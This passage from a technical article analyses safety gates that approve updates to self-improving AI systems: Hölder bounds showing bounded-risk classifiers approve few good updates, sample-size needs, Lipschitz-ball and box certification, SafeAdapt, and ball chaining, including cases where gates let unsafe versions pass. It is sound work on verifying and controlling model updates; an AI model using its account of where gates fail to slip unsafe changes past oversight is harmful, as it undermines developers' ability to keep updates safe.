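If the first sum is finite, the expected number of bad approvals is finite. The second sum must be infinite, because otherwise the gate would almost surely approve only finitely many good updates and the system would stop improving. The paper proves that many gates cannot meet both conditions.

### Why a stricter gate rejects good updates

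The gate takes some measurements x of each candidate. Let L(x) be the likelihood ratio, the probability of x for a safe candidate divided by its probability for an unsafe one. The proof assumes that the two groups overlap, so any set of measurements that safe candidates sometimes produce can also come from unsafe ones. Suppose the gate accepts whenever x lies in a set A. Write 1_A for the quantity that is 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise, and E⁻ for the average over unsafe candidates. Then

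δ = E⁻[1_A] and TPR = E⁻[L × 1_A].

Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product. For any number a above 1,

E⁻[L × 1_A] ≤ (E⁻[L^a])^(1/a) × (E⁻[1_A])^(1 − 1/a).

The first factor does not depend on the gate. Calling it C, and writing β for 1 − 1/a, gives

TPR_n ≤ C × δ_n^β.

Now suppose the risk falls as a power of n, so that δ_n ≤ c/n^p with p above 1. The true positive rates then add up to at most

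C × c^β × (1 + 1/2^(pβ) + 1/3^(pβ) + …),

which is finite if pβ is above 1. Such a β exists whenever E⁻[L^a] is finite for some a above p/(p − 1). Bounded risk then forces the expected number of good approvals to be finite.

The limit on approvals can be very low. Suppose the measurements in each group follow a bell curve, with the two means one standard deviation apart. With a = 3, C is about 2.7 and β is 2/3. If δ_n = 0.05/n², which is close to the shrinking shares in the Statistical Gödel Machine, the sum is at most 1.33, so this gate would approve fewer than two candidates on average, even in an endless run of good ones.

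The theorem does not cover every risk schedule with a finite total. If δ_n is proportional to 1/(n ln² n), the risks have a finite sum, but the Hölder bounds on the true positive rates have an infinite one. For the two bell curves, the best possible classifier meets both conditions with this schedule, because its true positive rates shrink slowly enough for the sum of these rates to grow without limit, though extremely slowly.

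### About 87 improvements in a million updates

For a finite run, the paper calculates the exact limit for the bell curves. The best use of a total risk B over N updates is to give each one B/N, because each extra bit of risk buys less than the one before. The largest possible sum of true positive rates is then

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + d),

where d is the distance between the curves in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

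With a million updates, a total risk of 1 and d = 1, each test may accept an unsafe candidate with probability one in a million, so the threshold must lie 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, or 3.75 above the safe average. A safe candidate then passes with probability 0.000087, so even if all million candidates are safe, the gate approves only about 87. With ten thousand updates it approves about 33, so a hundred times as many updates yield less than three times as many approvals. This limit applies to every schedule, including the slow ones to which the theorem does not apply.

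A total risk of 1 is also high, since it allows one expected bad approval if all the candidates are bad. Lowering the total risk to 0.05 reduces the limit from 87 to about 8.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifier gates on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. None met both conditions. Most of these classifiers kept the same threshold throughout, so their total risk could not have stayed finite however accurate they were. A more informative result is that the measurements barely distinguished safe updates from unsafe ones in three other simulated robots, where the two groups were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart. At a distance of 0.09, limiting total risk to 1 over a million updates allows fewer than two approvals.

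### What changes when the evidence can grow

These limits depend on a fixed distance between the groups. That is reasonable for a gate that uses only features of the weights, since measuring them again adds no information. But most gates in the earlier sections test how a candidate behaves, and they can run more tests. If one observation separates the groups by one standard deviation, the average of 23 independent observations separates them by √23, or about 4.8 standard deviations. At the same one-in-a-million risk, a safe candidate then passes about half the time, and the limit rises from 87 to over 500,000. This is consistent with the theorem, whose extension to changing distributions requires the separation to stay below a fixed value at every step.

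The theory paper also argues that a learned classifier would need training data that grow as n^(2p), where n is the update number. With p = 2, doubling n would require 16 times the data. This growth rate comes from an upper bound on the classifier's error, so that much data is enough, but less might also work.

Wu and colleagues prove a limit of their own in the appendix to the Statistical Gödel Machine paper. Compare each real candidate with an imaginary one that brings no improvement. Suppose no possible test result is more than C times as likely for the real candidate as for the imaginary one, and that the same C works for every attempt. The test accepts the imaginary candidate with probability at most α_k, so it accepts the real one with probability at most C × α_k. Adding these up gives

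E[number of approvals in the whole run] ≤ C × δ,

where δ is the total error budget. This has the same form as the Hölder bound with β = 1, so it holds for every schedule with a finite total. The bell curves escape it because their likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

With 512 yes-or-no observations per attempt, C can be as large as 2^512, which makes the bound useless as a forecast. The true limit can be much lower. For the typical small improvement simulated by Wu and colleagues, a normal approximation puts it at roughly 13 approvals in an endless run, even with the best possible test of that size. They add that a gate can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence over time.

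Sun and colleagues show how little more it may need. In continual validation, which tests each new AI data analyst on freshly simulated studies, a valid candidate passes update r with probability at least 1 − ζ if the number of simulated studies per scenario is at least

(8α′/γ²) × ln(max(2/δ_r, J/ζ)).

Here α′ is the 4.52% limit on false positives, γ is the candidate's margin below that limit, δ_r is the update's share of the error budget and J is the number of scenarios. With 64 scenarios and a candidate whose false-positive rate is 4%, the formula gives about 95,000 studies at the first update and 455,000 at the millionth for a 95% chance of passing, so the 500,000 that Sun and colleagues simulated would still be enough. Both conditions hold because the risks add up to at most 0.5%, and such candidates pass at least 95% of the time at every update, which makes the sum of the true positive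 rates infinite.

The same logarithm applies to betting tests, which need data roughly in proportion to ln(1/α). The table uses the budget 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. Its last column shows the highest possible chance of approving the small improvement from the simulations if the sample size stays at 512.

| Test number k | Evidence needed | Data compared with a single test at 5% | Best chance of approval with 512 observations |
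|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.2 times | 62% |
| 10 | 2,200 | 2.6 times | 15% |
| 40 | 32,800 | 3.5 times | 4% |
| 1,752 | 61 million | 6.0 times | 0.05% |

The last row corresponds to a year of Cursor's five-hour checkpoints. By then, a gate with a fixed sample approves almost nothing, while one that can collect six times as much data works as well as a single test did. The extra data is easy to collect from simulated studies or code completions but much harder to collect from patients, which is why the medical policies lost so much power over time.

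Small improvements are a more serious obstacle than the error budget. The amount of data needed grows as one over the square of the improvement, so an improvement two and a half times smaller takes about six times the data. On a score with a maximum, such as a success rate, improvements cannot stay large forever, because they can total at most 100 percentage points. Suppose the nth improvement is 1/(n(n + 1)), so that all the improvements total exactly 1, or 100 percentage points. The hundredth then raises the success rate by about 0.01 points. According to Wu and colleagues' sample-size formula, a standard test would need 4.6 billion tasks to have an 80% chance of approving that improvement.

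Continual validation avoids this problem because its fixed limit does not require improvement. The two conditions do not require improvement either, since they count approvals of safe candidates rather than measure how much the system improves.

### Accepting only what is provably safe

A gate can also avoid statistical errors by accepting only candidates that it can prove safe. The theory paper's example is the Lipschitz ball verifier. It starts from a version θ₀ that is known to be safe with some margin m, such as the smallest distance between a robot's path and any obstacle. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how sharply behaviour can respond to a change in the weights. If the weights move by a distance D, the path moves by at most L × D. The gate therefore accepts a candidate θ if

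distance between θ and θ₀ < r, where r = m/L.

The path then moves by less than m, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle. Checking a candidate takes one distance calculation and no test runs.

This rule is also a yes-or-no classifier, but it is consistent with the theorem because every candidate close enough to θ₀ is safe, so the safe and unsafe groups do not overlap there.

If the verifier accepts half of all proposals, it approves 500,000 out of a million, compared with 87 for the classifier. But each proposal must change the weights only slightly. In Scrivens's experiments with a 240-weight controller, the verifier approved all 500 proposals when each weight typically changed by 0.00033. The classifiers judged changes of about 0.01, and at that size the verifier would approve fewer than one in a million. All approved versions also stay inside one ball, so the system can never become better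 than the best version in that ball.

The theory paper applies the method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts only added numbers, in this case 147,456 of them. The certified property was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A version counted as safe if its perplexity on held-out text was below 32.6, twice the value after fine-tuning. All 50 sampled versions inside the ball were safe, and the gate's true positive rate was 35%. Outside the ball, 92 of 100 versions were also safe, so the ball excluded many safe versions.

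The proof was incomplete because its Lipschitz constant came from measurements at sampled points, multiplied by five as a safety margin. Fifty safe samples alone show with 95% confidence only that less than about 6% of such versions are unsafe. A model with low perplexity can still write something harmful.

The paper derives a formula for a proved constant in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. With that formula, the safe ball has room for about 3.5 training steps in a network of GPT-2's size and about 2.3 in one with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Even these figures look too high, because they match a calculation that omits how much later layers can magnify a change, a factor the paper's derivation includes. For the robot controllers, Scrivens reports calculated constants for up to 17,408 weights, where the radius is only 0.00003. The guarantee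 covers a fixed list of start and target positions.

### Certified regions of weights

A ball treats all directions alike, although some weights matter much more than others. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give every weight its own interval, so that the certified region is a box. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a standard for the current task, such as a minimum accuracy.
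2. Search for a large box around the current weights in which even the worst version meets the standard.
3. Train on the new task in any way, and after each update move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

The guarantee does not depend on the new data or the training method, so it holds even if someone chooses the data maliciously.

To find the worst case in step 2, the method uses interval arithmetic, which passes ranges of values through the network. If a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input is 3, the result lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The next layer takes this interval as its input. Interval arithmetic is fast, needing at most four times the computation of running the network once, but it ignores how quantities depend on each other. If a later layer subtracts that result from itself, the true answer is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.6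 to 0.6. These errors build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network they can leave the early layers with almost no room to change.

The experiments therefore certified only small networks or small parts of large ones: a handwritten-digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one further layer, the last layer of the image classifier ResNet18, and single layers that classify the output of frozen language models. In a hate-speech test, the classifying layer learned from five new datasets while keeping a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the original one. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than with unrestricted training. The language models never changed, so these results do not show that the method can certify updates to a whole language model.

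The largest box is not always the most useful, because the search tends to give room to weights that hardly affect the output and to fix the ones the next task needs. In one experiment with digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box and 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used some data from that task to decide which weights should stay free. A developer who doesn't know what the system will learn next cannot choose the weights this way.

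The certified property is an average over a task, which the developer must estimate from a finite sample. With 1,000 test cases, the correction for 95% confidence is about 3.9 percentage points. If the developer fixes the box of allowed weights before drawing these cases, one test of the worst case in the box covers every later version that stays inside it. The developer does not have to divide the 5% chance of error among updates, however many follow. But rare failures can occur even when the average is acceptable. Each additional task the developer wants to protect also adds a box, and the weights must stay inside all of them, which leaves less room for learning.

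### A proof for every dangerous state

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same kind of box for reinforcement learning, but certifies individual decisions instead of an average. Someone first marks every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then lists all states with at least one such action and searches for a box in which the agent chooses a safe action in every listed state.

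An agent's network gives each action a probability, and the proof assumes that the agent always takes the most probable one. Let M be the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. Every version in the box must give the safe actions a total probability above M/(M + 1) in every listed state. If M = 3, for example, the safe actions together have more than 75%, so at least one has more than 25%. The unsafe actions share less than 25%, so none of them can be the most probable. Every version in the box is therefore certain to avoid all the marked actions.

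In one experiment, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake on a grid of 16 squares, then learned a second map with the holes in different places. After ordinary training on the second map, it avoided the holes on the first map in only 10% of runs and never reached the goal there. With a standard method that discourages changes to important weights, it avoided the holes in 60% of runs and reached the goal in 30%. With SafeAdapt, it avoided the holes in every run and reached the goal in 90%. The agent learned the second map perfectly with all three methods. On a grid of 64 squares, SafeAdapt preserved safety in every run but solved the new map in only 88% of runs, while the other methods solved it every time.

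The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units for the lake game and 256 for a second game. The proof needs a complete list of dangerous states, which is possible on a small grid but not for all the prompts a language model might receive. The proof also covers only the original task, and Anisimov and colleagues do not certify that the agent avoids the holes in the new map, either while it learns or afterwards.

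### Moving from one region to the next

To improve beyond a certified region, or ball, a system needs a new ball around a new starting point. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. When the system nears the edge of its ball, the gate checks the current version, measures its margin again and builds another ball around it. A simulated robot arm went through ten balls and ended about 17 times as far from its starting weights as the first ball allowed. Its reward rose by 4.3 points, and the gate approved no unsafe versions.

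Improvement can also stop. When Scrivens added obstacles, the best path ran close to them, and in a typical run the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001. The balls shrank as the margin fell, and the reward stopped rising after about six balls. In one of five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe versions in 400 checks. The radius of the balls depended on an estimated Lipschitz constant, so it was not a proven limit.

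The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, by training about 1.3 million added weights. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball and needed no new test. The other 42 each triggered a check with ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts per check. The model failed 20 of 49 checks, and its final version, which scored 0.98, was unsafe by this standard. The radius calculation used a margin of 1 for a perfect score of 1, although a score of 0.98 already counted as a failure.

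Chaining reduces the number of safety tests, but each new ball still depends on one. If these tests can pass an unsafe version, their error probabilities must also have a finite sum. A long chain then needs slowly increasing amounts of evidence, as a statistical gate does.
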